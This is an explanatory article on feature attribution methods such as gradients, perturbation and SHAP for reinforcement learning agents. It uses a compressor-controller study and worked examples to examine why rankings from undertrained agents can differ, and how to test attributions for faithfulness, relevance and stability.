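# Feature attributions from undertrained reinforcement learning agents: why they can mislead and how to check them

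## What a feature attribution says about a policy

A feature attribution is a score for each input of a model, measuring how much that input contributed to a chosen output. Engineers use these scores to explain reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error how to act. A neural network usually makes the agent's decisions, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision off the network's weights, so a finding like "this controller relies mostly on pressure" is useful. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and classifies feature importance among the methods that explain a single choice of action, rather than a whole policy or a sequence of moves. The formula that produces the scores works on any network, so even an agent that has barely begun to learn gets a full set of scores, and those may have little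 to do with its task.

### The agent and its training

For example, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed-air controller trained in simulation for a toolmaking plant with three compressors. In one set-up, the network receives seven numbers at each time step: the system pressure, three forecasts of air demand reaching 15 seconds ahead, and the current level of each compressor. It outputs a setpoint for each compressor.

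The agent here is the controller, and the environment is everything it acts on: the tanks, the machines, and the factory's demand for air. The state describes the environment at one moment, and the observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. Work on attribution often treats the two as the same and calls each number in the observation a feature or an input. A policy, written π, is the function that maps an observation to an action. It returns either one action or a probability for each possible action.

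After every action the agent receives a reward. For the compressors it is minus the sum of the electricity cost, a penalty for pressure above a reference level and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed machine on and off too often. The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, and it is the usual measure of how well the agent performs. Training algorithms generally maximise a discounted version of it,

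$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Bezold and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Many algorithms also train a value function alongside the policy, often as a second network, to estimate the return that the agent can expect from a given state.

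Training starts from random weights. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy, records what happened and adjusts the weights so that actions with good results become more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at some point in training. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, including the starting weights, so runs with different seeds start with different policies. An undertrained agent is one whose policy does not yet perform the task competently, either because training stopped early or because it failed. For example, Bezold and colleagues found that soft actor-critic, an alternative to the algorithm they chose, did not converge reliably on the compressor task even after some tuning.

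### Gradients and perturbations

The simplest attribution is a slope. For a policy with weights θ and a state s, the absolute gradient for input j is

$$g_j(s) = \left| \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s)}{\partial s_j} \right|.$$

A large slope means that a small change in the input would change the action a lot. Standard neural network software computes the slope directly, and Bezold and colleagues averaged it over 800 randomly generated states to get one score per input. The slope at a single point can be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages it over several copies of the input with random noise added. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies.

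Perturbation methods make a larger change and measure what happens to the output. If y(x) is the output for input x, and x₍ⱼ₎ is the same input with feature j altered, the score is

$$S_j(x) = y(x) - y(x_{(j)}).$$

The analyst decides what "altered" means. A sensor reading, for instance, might be replaced with the average reading. For images, Greydanus and colleagues (2018) blurred a small patch around one pixel at a time and measured the change in either the policy or the value estimate. The analyst can also sweep an input through a range of values. Bezold and colleagues held the pressure at fixed levels between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and plotted the response of their trained policy. A sweep produces a curve, which contains more information than a single score. In the set-ups with several compressors, the curve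 had steps where rising demand brought in another machine.

Changing one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that duplicate each other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a vehicle at a junction where a road sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. The vehicle turns right if it detects either reading and picks a side at random if it detects neither. It still turns right when only one reading is hidden, so both perturbation scores are zero, even though the two readings together raise the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1.

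### SHAP values

Shapley values get around this by hiding the inputs in every combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in random order, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. At the junction, the first reading added raises the output by 0.5 and the second leaves it unchanged, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

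In symbols, with F the set of all inputs,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

A coalition C is any set of inputs that leaves out j, and v(C) is the model's output given only the inputs in C. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the members of C come before j. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. One of them, efficiency, requires the values to add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between the output given every input and the output given none.

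Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Computing v(C) is difficult because a network with seven inputs cannot run on four. The usual solution is to fill in the missing inputs from background data, a sample of states. The software keeps the real values of the inputs in C, takes the rest from a background state, runs the network on the combined input, and averages the output over many such combinations. When no inputs are known, the result is the average output over the background data, called the base value.

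Some of the hybrids may be states that could never occur. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over states that the policy visits and that agree with the known inputs. However, their approach can give a non-zero value to an input that the network never uses, if that input is correlated with one it does use. Borrowing from background data gives the unused input exactly zero, which looks like the better answer for an analyst who wants to know what one particular network computes.

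Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the output for every coalition of inputs. Seven inputs have 128 coalitions, which is easily manageable. The 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board have 65,536, which Beechey and colleagues put at the limit of what is feasible. For larger problems, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear model to the results, and the model's coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. The background sample can be small. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues compared samples of different sizes on six simulated control tasks, using 1,000 background states as the reference, and judged about five or more states to be sufficient. They tested numerical precision, and only on well-trained agents. More background data will bring the estimate closer to the policy's SHAP values whether the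 policy is good or bad.

### A linear policy by hand

Suppose a policy sets one compressor from two inputs: p, the deviation of the pressure from its target, and d, the forecast demand on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the action be

$$a = 0.3 - 1.0\,p + 0.5\,d,$$

so that low pressure and high demand both call for more air. In the background data p averages 0.1 and d averages 0.4, which makes the base value 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The state to explain has p = −0.2 and d = 0.8, and the policy's output there is 0.9.

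With neither input known, the output is 0.4. With only the pressure known, it is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. With only the forecast known, it is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, and with both known, it is 0.9. Pressure therefore adds 0.3 whether it becomes known first (from 0.4 to 0.7) or second (from 0.6 to 0.9). The forecast adds 0.2 in either order. The SHAP values are 0.3 for pressure and 0.2 for the forecast, and they sum to 0.5, the difference between the output of 0.9 and the base value of 0.4.

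Order made no difference because the policy is linear. For any policy of the form b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, adding input j to a coalition swaps wⱼE[xⱼ] for wⱼxⱼ and leaves every other term alone. The bracket in the Shapley formula is then the same for every coalition, the fractions sum to one, and

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j]).$$

Lundberg and Lee state this result for independent inputs. They give the base value as b, which is correct when the inputs average zero. In general, the base value is b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ].

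An input's SHAP value depends on its distance from the average in the background data as well as on the network's weight wⱼ. If pressure had averaged −0.2 instead of 0.1 in that data, its SHAP value in this state would be zero, even though the policy would be the same. Pressure has a SHAP value of +0.3 here because it was unusually low, which pushed the output up, but raising the pressure would lower the output. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, warns against confusing a Shapley value with a slope or with the effect of removing the input from the model.

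For this policy, the absolute gradients are 1.0 for pressure and 0.5 for the forecast in every state. Replacing one input with its background average gives the same scores as SHAP. The methods stop agreeing when the policy is nonlinear. If the setpoint is capped at 1 and would otherwise be well above 1 in some state, every gradient in that state is zero, but SHAP still divides the difference between 1 and the base value among the inputs.

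### From single states to a ranking

A SHAP value explains one output in one state. To say which inputs matter in general, analysts average the absolute values over N states:

$$FI_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\phi_j^{(n)}\right|.$$

This is global importance, and sorting the inputs by it gives the ranking that most papers plot as a bar chart. Here is the linear policy again, over four states that also serve as the background data:

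| State | p | d | Action | SHAP, pressure | SHAP, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Mean absolute value | | | | 0.150 | 0.125 |

For a linear policy, global importance is the size of the weight times the input's mean absolute distance from its average. Without the absolute values, both columns would average zero. Pressure ranks first, but by much less than the two-to-one ratio of the gradients, because the forecast varies more across these states. In state 2 the forecast outranks pressure, but the overall ranking doesn't show this.

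When an agent has several actions, they have to be combined to get one importance score for each input. Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of all the compressor setpoints, so an input that raises one setpoint and lowers another by the same amount scores zero. Engelhardt and colleagues computed the importance separately for each action, divided it by that action's standard deviation and averaged the results, so opposite effects don't cancel.

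The analyst also has to choose which output to explain, most commonly the action. Attributions for the value estimate rank inputs by their influence on the agent's forecast of its return, not on its behaviour. Attributions for the return itself can differ from those for the action, because an input can change the action without changing the return. Engelhardt and colleagues considered explaining the return of an episode but postponed it because it requires more computation.

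The choice of states also matters. Bezold and colleagues sampled states at random, using 1,024 as background data and 120 to explain. Engelhardt and colleagues took theirs from episodes the agent had played, as did Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) in *ReShap*, a method for turning a trained policy into a simpler one that people can read. Random states may include situations the agent never meets. Visited states are realistic, but they shift as the agent learns, so two checkpoints can produce different rankings partly because they visited different states. To compare the checkpoints as functions, an analyst has to explain both on the same states with the same background data.

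None of these formulas contains the reward, the return or the amount of training. A gradient can be computed for any differentiable network, and a perturbation needs only two runs of the network. The fairness conditions behind Shapley values constrain only how an output is divided among the inputs, and Beechey and colleagues point out that their construction applies to both optimal and non-optimal policies. One of these conditions, efficiency, guarantees that some input receives credit whenever the output differs from the base value, as it generally does even at random starting weights. Only a policy with a constant output gets zeros throughout. Qian and colleagues came close to that case with an agent for the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* that took a single action in all its recorded play. Its SHAP values were negligible, but the chart of their mean absolute values still appeared beside those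 of the other agents, though Qian and colleagues give the reason in the caption and point out the axis scale. An agent a few iterations into training is harder to spot, because its output varies with its inputs and its bars can be as tall as any other agent's.

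## A compressor controller explained after five training iterations

The compressor controller described above is the most direct published example of the problem. Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for a trained agent and for one trained for only five iterations, and the two feature rankings differed. The early result takes up one chart and a short passage in a paper mostly about explaining trained agents, so it is closer to a warning than to an experiment. Still, the trained agents' scores make it possible to check how well supported the warning is.

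### The agent and its explanation

The plant has one fixed-speed compressor, which is either on or off, and two variable-speed compressors. Each is rated at 30 kW, and together they feed tanks and pipes holding about 5 cubic metres. Bezold and colleagues recorded the plant every five seconds for about two weeks and used the measurements to set up their simulation. They trained agents for four set-ups: one compressor with a single demand forecast, and all three compressors with one, three or five forecasts. The early checkpoint comes from the set-up with three compressors and three forecasts, which has seven inputs.

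The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which follows the usual cycle of collecting experience and adjusting the weights. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fixed proportion per iteration, here 30 percent. The network has two layers of 128 units and an LSTM, a component that carries information from one time step to the next.

Some evidence suggests that training worked. On one representative day of factory data, the trained agent kept the pressure lower than the installed controller did, stayed below the 8 bar limit and used about 4 percent less energy. Bezold and colleagues left testing on more days to future work.

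The SHAP analysis used random states, 1,024 for the background and 120 to explain. These suit a comparison between checkpoints because they don't depend on what either policy does, but they also break the links between inputs. In the running plant, the compressor levels depend on the agent's earlier setpoints, and the pressure depends on the levels and the demand. In a random state, any pressure can occur with any set of levels. Each state contains only the seven inputs, but the LSTM's memory also affects the output, so the scores describe the policy for whatever memory the analysis supplied.

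### The two rankings

These are the scores for the trained agent with three compressors and three forecasts. Bezold and colleagues scaled each method's results so that its highest score is 1.

| Input | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressor level 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Forecast, 5 seconds ahead | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Compressor level 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Forecast, 15 seconds ahead | 0.11 | 0.13 |
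| Forecast, 10 seconds ahead | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Compressor level 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Pressure leads by a wide margin, which makes physical sense because it immediately reflects whether supply is keeping up with demand. Both methods also ranked it first for the agents in all four set-ups. The set-ups have three, five, seven and nine inputs, so if the four SHAP rankings were random, pressure would lead all of them about once in 945 tries. Training therefore reliably produces a policy that responds strongly to pressure, even if the rest of the ranking is open to doubt.

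After five iterations, by contrast, compressor level 1 was the most important input, and pressure and the forecasts mattered less, according to the text and the chart's caption. Bezold and colleagues call this ranking incorrect, though whether it is depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. They suggest that it reflects arbitrary patterns, noise or initialisation bias, which is the leftover influence of the random starting weights. They conclude that an explanation is informative only once the policy performs reasonably and behaves plausibly. They deliberately showed the early ranking for only one set-up so that readers would not read too much into patterns from early or failed training.

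### How large the contrast is

In their discussion of SHAP, Bezold and colleagues write that the first forecast ranks next after pressure in every set-up they tested. In this set-up, however, compressor level 1 scores 0.28 and the first forecast 0.27, which is best read as a tie. The sampling error can be roughly estimated by assuming a linear policy and an input sampled evenly over its range, which spreads the absolute SHAP values evenly between zero and twice their mean. Over 120 states, the standard error of the mean is then about 5 percent of its value, or 0.015 for a score of 0.28, so a new sample of states could easily swap the two inputs.

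With further training, compressor level 1 fell only from first place to joint second by SHAP value. Pressure changed more, rising from a subordinate role to a score more than three times that of any other input. By gradient, compressor level 1 ranks sixth out of seven in the trained agent, but the early chart shows only SHAP values, so there is no early gradient ranking for comparison.

The two methods may disagree about compressor level 1 because the policy responds to it in jumps. The gradient is close to zero on either side of a jump, and few of the 800 random states used for the gradients would fall on one. SHAP, however, compares states from both sides. The trained policies did jump as forecast demand rose, but Bezold and colleagues did not publish a similar sweep over compressor levels, so this explanation is still a guess.

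The SHAP values also explain the sum of the three setpoints, in which opposite effects cancel. When pressure is low, every machine should supply more air, so the effects of pressure on the setpoints add up. A compressor level is useful for deciding which machine should do the work, which can mean raising one setpoint while lowering another. The trained agent could therefore depend on the compressor levels more than its chart suggests. Bezold and colleagues note in their discussion that low scores do not necessarily make the levels unimportant, and they call for more work on them.

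The compressor level that matters most also varies among the trained agents. The three set-ups with all the compressors differ only in the number of forecasts. With one forecast, level 2 has the highest SHAP score of any level, at 0.25. With three forecasts it is level 1, at 0.28, and with five it is level 3, at 0.60, not far below the first forecast at 0.69. The number of forecasts may change which level matters most to the policy, but the differences are probably at least partly due to chance variation between training runs. If they are due to chance, the early agent's higher score for level 1 than for levels 2 and 3 needs no special explanation either.

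Pressure's narrow range may have lowered its place in the early ranking. In the plots for the set-up with one forecast, normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, because its zero point is the target pressure, while the forecasts and the levels of the variable-speed machines run from 0 to 1. In a linear policy, an input's global importance is the size of its weight multiplied by the input's mean absolute distance from its average. That distance is 0.15 for a pressure sampled evenly over its range and 0.25 for an input sampled evenly from 0 to 1, so with equal weights, pressure would score 40 percent less than a compressor level. The trained agent in the same set-up shows an effect of about this size. The forecast's gradient is only 0.54 times the gradient for pressure, but its SHAP score is 0.99 times the score for pressure. If the early agent's states had the same ranges, pressure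 could have ranked first only if the policy had learned an unusually strong response to it.

### What the early chart leaves out

The chart describes one checkpoint from one set-up. Bezold and colleagues report no repeated seeds, no untrained copy of the network and no error bars. They also do not report the early agent's return, although the case is meant to show that attributions depend on performance. Readers cannot find iteration five on the learning curve, because it plots reward against training time in seconds and the table of settings lists neither the total number of iterations nor the number of time steps in each. Five iterations is very little training for most tasks, so the agent was probably incompetent, but the paper does not show how incompetent it was.

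Because of these gaps, the data can't separate the three explanations that Bezold and colleagues offer. The data do rule out one version of the noise explanation, that the rankings differ only because of which 120 random states were chosen. That choice adds an error of roughly 5 percent to each score, but pressure would have to lose more than two thirds of its score to turn the trained agent's ranking into the early one. The two policies must therefore respond to their inputs differently, and it is still unclear why the early policy responded as it did.

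If the starting weights caused the ranking, it should look much the same before training as after five iterations. Computing SHAP values for the network at iteration zero would settle this, and would take no more work than the chart Bezold and colleagues published. Without that comparison, the influence of the starting weights is only plausible. The ranking can change completely even when PPO keeps the policy close to its random start, because PPO limits changes in the probabilities of actions. During training, it adds random noise to the setpoints to explore, while the SHAP values explain the policy's output without that noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and some change in pressure at first shifts the average setpoint by 0.01. Training could make that shift ten times as large, 0.1, while altering the probability of an action one standard deviation away by only about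 9 percent.

Training could also have added noise. In five iterations the agent learns from five batches of experience, and a few unusual episodes might push the weights in a direction that later batches would correct. Retraining the agent several times from the same starting weights, with different random episodes, would test this. If the ranking changes between runs, the experience is responsible. If it stays the same, the cause is the starting weights or the task.

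"Arbitrary patterns" is harder to test because the phrase describes an outcome and may not be a separate cause. A policy might depend arbitrarily on compressor level 1 because high readings happened to coincide with good rewards in the first few batches, which is training noise. The dependence might also have been there from the start.

The early agent may also have begun to learn something useful, a possibility the three explanations leave out. The reward penalizes switching the fixed-speed compressor too often, and whether a setpoint will switch that machine depends on its current state. A policy that first learned to leave the machine as it was would therefore depend heavily on that compressor's level. But a random ranking would put one of the three compressor levels first in three cases out of seven, so a single chart is weak evidence either way. Several runs with different seeds would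 give better evidence. If the fixed-speed machine's level came first in most of them, the task itself would be the likely reason. If the leading input changed from seed to seed, the early ranking would be hard to attribute to anything the agents had learned about compressors.

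## What it means for an early attribution to mislead

In the caption to their early chart, Bezold and colleagues write that compressor level 1 "is incorrectly identified as the most relevant input". If "relevant" means the input that most affected that particular network's setpoints, the chart may well be right. If it means the input that a compressor controller ought to use, the chart is probably wrong, but SHAP values for a policy don't measure that. The chart also may not show what such agents generally do after five iterations, because a different seed might have produced a different ranking.

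People call an attribution misleading when it is unfaithful to the network, faithful but irrelevant to the task, or unstable. Each fault can occur without the others, and each needs a different test.

### Three faults and how to test for them

An attribution is unfaithful when its scores do not match what the network computes. The review *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one test for this, called erasure. The analyst alters the inputs with the highest scores, which should change the output, and then the inputs with the lowest scores, which should not. The test requires only the network and some states. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applies a test of this kind to neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. Altering the single customer with the highest gradient score changed the network's choice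 of next stop in 46 to 52 percent of steps. Randomisation tests, which replace the learned weights with random ones, also check for unfaithfulness.

Unfaithfulness comes from the attribution method, and it can affect good agents as well as bad ones. In the earlier example of the capped setpoint, the gradients are zero even though the inputs pushed the setpoint past the cap. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discusses models for which even exact Shapley values give an irrelevant input a higher score than a relevant one. An input is relevant in this sense if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that is enough to fix the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because tests of faithfulness are proxies with their own assumptions and their verdicts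 vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies the network and so loses information. They would rather grade how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input than pass or fail it.

A faithful attribution is irrelevant to the task when the inputs with high scores have little effect on the return. To test for this, the analyst removes an input, runs some episodes and compares the returns. If the return falls, the policy was benefiting from the input. If it stays the same, either the input is useless or the agent hasn't learned to use it. For example, disconnecting a pressure sensor doesn't affect a controller that ignores pressure, but it would probably make a good controller perform much worse. So for an undertrained agent, the test can reveal an input that changes the action for no benefit,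 but not which inputs the task requires. Finding those takes a competent policy, or a comparison of agents trained with and without the input.

An attribution is unstable when another seed or a slightly later checkpoint gives a different ranking. Repeating the calculation on several seeds and checkpoints, with the same states and background data, allows a measurement of how well the rankings agree. Some of the disagreement could come from random sampling in the explanation software, which rerunning the software on a single network would reveal. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that changing the network's seed altered the importance scores a lot for networks trained on data from four online courses. Changing the explainer's seed altered them much less, and hardly at all for two of the courses.

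Attributions from well-trained networks can also vary with the random seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which SHAP values were volatile when researchers retrained the same architecture with new seeds. Afifi's routing networks came within 3 percent of the best known solutions on average, yet networks with different seeds agreed on the most important customer only about half the time. They agreed on the dominant category of input, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, between 63 and 99 percent of the time. A claim about categories, such as "the forecasts matter more than the compressor levels", may therefore hold across seeds more often than a full ranking of inputs.

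Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) describe a more extreme case in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained several networks from different seeds to imitate the same optimal policy. They used a model checker, a program that computes which states a policy can reach and how likely each transition is, to find networks that behaved identically. Some of these networks had different gradient rankings. Training for better performance can't remove this disagreement, because the networks already behave identically.

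Those rankings can all be faithful even though they disagree. Suppose two sensors always show the same reading. One network could use only the first sensor and another only the second. The networks would behave identically, but their gradient rankings would be opposite, and both rankings would be right. This contradicts what Jacovi and Goldberg list as a common assumption in the field: models that make the same decisions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently has failed. A faithful method should give different answers when the networks differ, so it is a mistake to treat any one answer as typical.

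A change between checkpoints can also be a sign of learning. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to predict an agent's Shapley values while the agent was still learning the code-breaking game Mastermind. With only one or two updates of this network per agent update, its error spiked at about the time the agent's return rose sharply. With ten or more, the error stayed fairly low. The correct attributions were probably changing too quickly for the less frequently updated networks to track.

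### The argument from incompetence

The reasoning behind Bezold and colleagues' warning seems to go roughly like this:

1. The agent performs the task badly.
2. An agent that performs badly has not learned which inputs matter for the task.
3. An attribution describes how the agent's policy responds to its inputs.
4. So the attribution does not show which inputs matter for the task.
5. So the attribution is meaningless.

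An agent's performance is easy to measure, but poor performance only makes it less likely, not impossible, that the agent has learned which inputs matter. The linear compressor policy from earlier lowers its output as pressure rises. Reversing the sign on pressure makes it pump more air as pressure rises, which is the opposite of what a controller should do. Global importance uses absolute values, so the ranking stays the same, with pressure still first, and a sensible ranking therefore doesn't prove that the policy works well.

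The third step assumes that the attribution is faithful to the network. Without that assumption, there would be no reason to expect the attribution scores to reflect the agent's incompetence. The argument therefore can't also establish that SHAP described the network inaccurately, which is what "incorrectly identified" suggests.

The final step fails because an early policy may really respond most to an input unrelated to the task, perhaps due to its starting weights. A method that ranks this input first is then correct about the policy, and a method that ranked pressure first would be wrong, even if its chart looked much better. Nobody should read the ranking as a description of the task or of the agent that training will eventually produce, so the fourth step still holds.

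"Meaningless" is a fairer description of attributions from an agent that barely responds to its inputs. In Beechey and Şimşek's experiment, the agent started out choosing at random, so its actions and value estimates did not depend on the inputs and the correct attributions were close to zero. Scores this small can still fill a chart, as they did for the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent. An analyst can avoid this problem by publishing the size of each score as well as its rank, in the units of the output, without rescaling the largest to 1.

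### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. The framework formalises the difference between influencing an action and influencing the return. It separately explains the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. All three explanations use the Shapley formula, but each has its own definition of v(C), the quantity that the inputs in a coalition C produce together.

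For behaviour, v(C) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when it knows only the inputs in C:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = E\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\right].$$

The average is over the states that the policy visits and that match s on the known inputs. For continuous actions such as setpoints, the expected action replaces the probability.

For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return from s when the agent has this partial knowledge in s and full knowledge everywhere else:

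$$\tilde{v}_s^{\pi}(C) = E_{\mu}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right],$$

where μ is the policy that acts on the inputs in C whenever it is in s and follows π in all other states. An input can get credit here only by changing what the agent does in s, and only if that changes the return. For predictions, v(C) is the average value estimate over the visited states that match s on the known inputs. The agent's actions stay as they are, and the estimate doesn't have to be accurate.

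SHAP values for a policy belong to the behaviour category, although SHAP fills in the missing inputs from background data. SHAP values for a value function belong to the prediction category. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier work with Shapley values often left unclear whether it was explaining behaviour or predictions, and that none of it explained outcomes. One obstacle to explaining outcomes is the amount of computation, because an outcome attribution needs an expected return for every combination of a state and a coalition.

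The earlier junction example shows how much behaviour and outcome attributions can differ. The arrow and the distance each have a behaviour attribution of 0.25 for the right turn. But both roads to the destination are equally long, so each reading has an outcome attribution of zero. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The expected return there is 9 with both readings and 4 with neither, and each reading has an outcome attribution of 2.5.

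### An early policy that follows the clock

The same calculation works for an undertrained agent. Suppose a controller operates two identical compressors, A and B. It observes whether the pressure is low or high and whether the current minute is even or odd, and the four combinations are equally likely. Each episode consists of one decision, which is to run A, run B or run neither. The return is 1 if the controller runs either compressor at low pressure or neither at high pressure, and 0 otherwise. The minute doesn't affect the return.

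Early in training, the policy runs a machine with probability 0.6 at low pressure and 0.4 at high pressure, so it is only slightly better than chance. Whenever it runs one, it picks A in even minutes and B in odd ones. In an even minute with low pressure, the coalitions have these values:

| Known inputs | Probability of running A | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pressure only | 0.30 | 0.6 |
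| Clock only | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The behaviour attribution of the clock, for the action of running A, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.50-0.25)+(0.60-0.30)\right] = 0.275,$$

and for pressure it is ½[(0.30 − 0.25) + (0.60 − 0.50)] = 0.075. The outcome attributions come from the last column. Learning the clock never changes the expected return, so the clock has exactly zero, and pressure has 0.1. An accurate value estimate would be 0.6 in all four states, which makes both prediction attributions zero. Each kind of attribution gives a different answer for the same policy in the same state, and all of them are right.

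Now suppose training continues until the policy always runs a machine at low pressure and never at high pressure, and it still uses the clock to choose between A and B. The next table gives the mean absolute attributions over the four states. The behaviour scores are also averaged over the three actions.

| | Early policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Behaviour, pressure | 0.07 | 0.33 |
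| Behaviour, clock | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Outcome, pressure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Outcome, clock | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour ranking reverses, much as it did for Bezold and colleagues, but the early ranking was accurate for the early policy. The clock's score does not change, because the return is the same whichever machine runs, so training creates no pressure to reduce the score. A perfect policy can therefore depend on an irrelevant input, and a behaviour attribution will correctly include it.

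Outcome attributions expose the clock, but they are not a complete solution for undertrained agents because they describe what the current policy gains from each input. Pressure is the only input that matters for the task, yet it scores only 0.1 for the early policy because the policy makes so little use of it. If the policy had ignored pressure altogether, pressure would have scored zero.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that attributions for actions explain the neural network more than the agent, whose aim is reward. In one of their examples, two agents in the same situation both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid a different ball. An explanation based only on matching the action would highlight the same features for both. Their criticism is fair if the question is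 what the agent has learned to achieve, but an analyst who wants to know what a half-trained network is doing needs the explanation of the network.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Bezold and colleagues compared their early ranking with the trained agent's ranking and with what an engineer would expect from physics. They were judging its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and didn't test its faithfulness, meaning whether it matches the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should keep plausibility out of any test of faithfulness. People can't tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the network, because if they understood the network they wouldn't need the explanation. The test also shouldn't depend on what the right answer would have been, since a method has to be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

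They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, yet the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. The compressor charts have a similar pattern, with a sensible ranking from the competent agent and an odd one from the incompetent agent. Either a faithful method or one like the imaginary system could produce that pattern, so the improvement with training is not in itself evidence that SHAP is faithful.

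It is also easy to find an attribution plausible. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports that people more readily accept explanations that agree with what they already believe. Specialists can be misled too. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a simulated taxi task and interpreted the swapped values. They corrected this in 2025 and wrote that their discussion had considered only some of the interactions between inputs. Bezold and colleagues found that, in a trained agent, the fixed-speed compressor's level tended to lower the total output when that compressor was off. They called this counterintuitive and cautiously suggested that even the machine's minimum output might exceed a low demand. That could be right, but this strange result was given a physical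 explanation, whereas the one from the early agent was treated as an error.

Others do regard plausibility as a virtue. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a goal in its own right, partly because people find explanations easier to interpret and accept when they match expectations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) instead treats it as an incentive of the explainer and calls pursuing it an ethical issue. Acceptance is a risky goal when the explanation is of a controller, since an operator who accepts a bad policy because its explanation looks familiar is worse off than one who got no explanation.

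Expected physics is still useful for judging the policy. If tests have shown that an attribution is reasonably faithful, an implausible ranking is a sign that the agent may have learned something wrong, and finding such signs is one of the main reasons to compute attributions. Without those tests, an implausible ranking could mean a bad policy or a bad method. It casts some doubt on the method if the agent performs well, but it hardly counts against SHAP if the agent is only five iterations into training, when strange behaviour is expected.

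### What users want to know

Hardly anyone who asks for a feature ranking wants to know about a network that training will soon change. An engineer may want to decide whether a pressure sensor is worth its price, or whether the finished controller will be safe. A correct description of iteration five helps with neither decision, and many readers will take it for a description of compressor control even if it is captioned correctly. On this view, the ranking's faithfulness to the network doesn't matter, and Bezold and colleagues were right to warn people against relying on it.

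A similar dispute exists in work on Shapley values for ordinary prediction models. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right way to handle missing inputs depends on the application, and found that a different choice worked better for credit risk than for biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model does, even if the model is poor, whereas a biologist uses the model only to study the biology. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes this as a tension in the field. Most people who look at a compressor controller's ranking are probably closer to the biologist.

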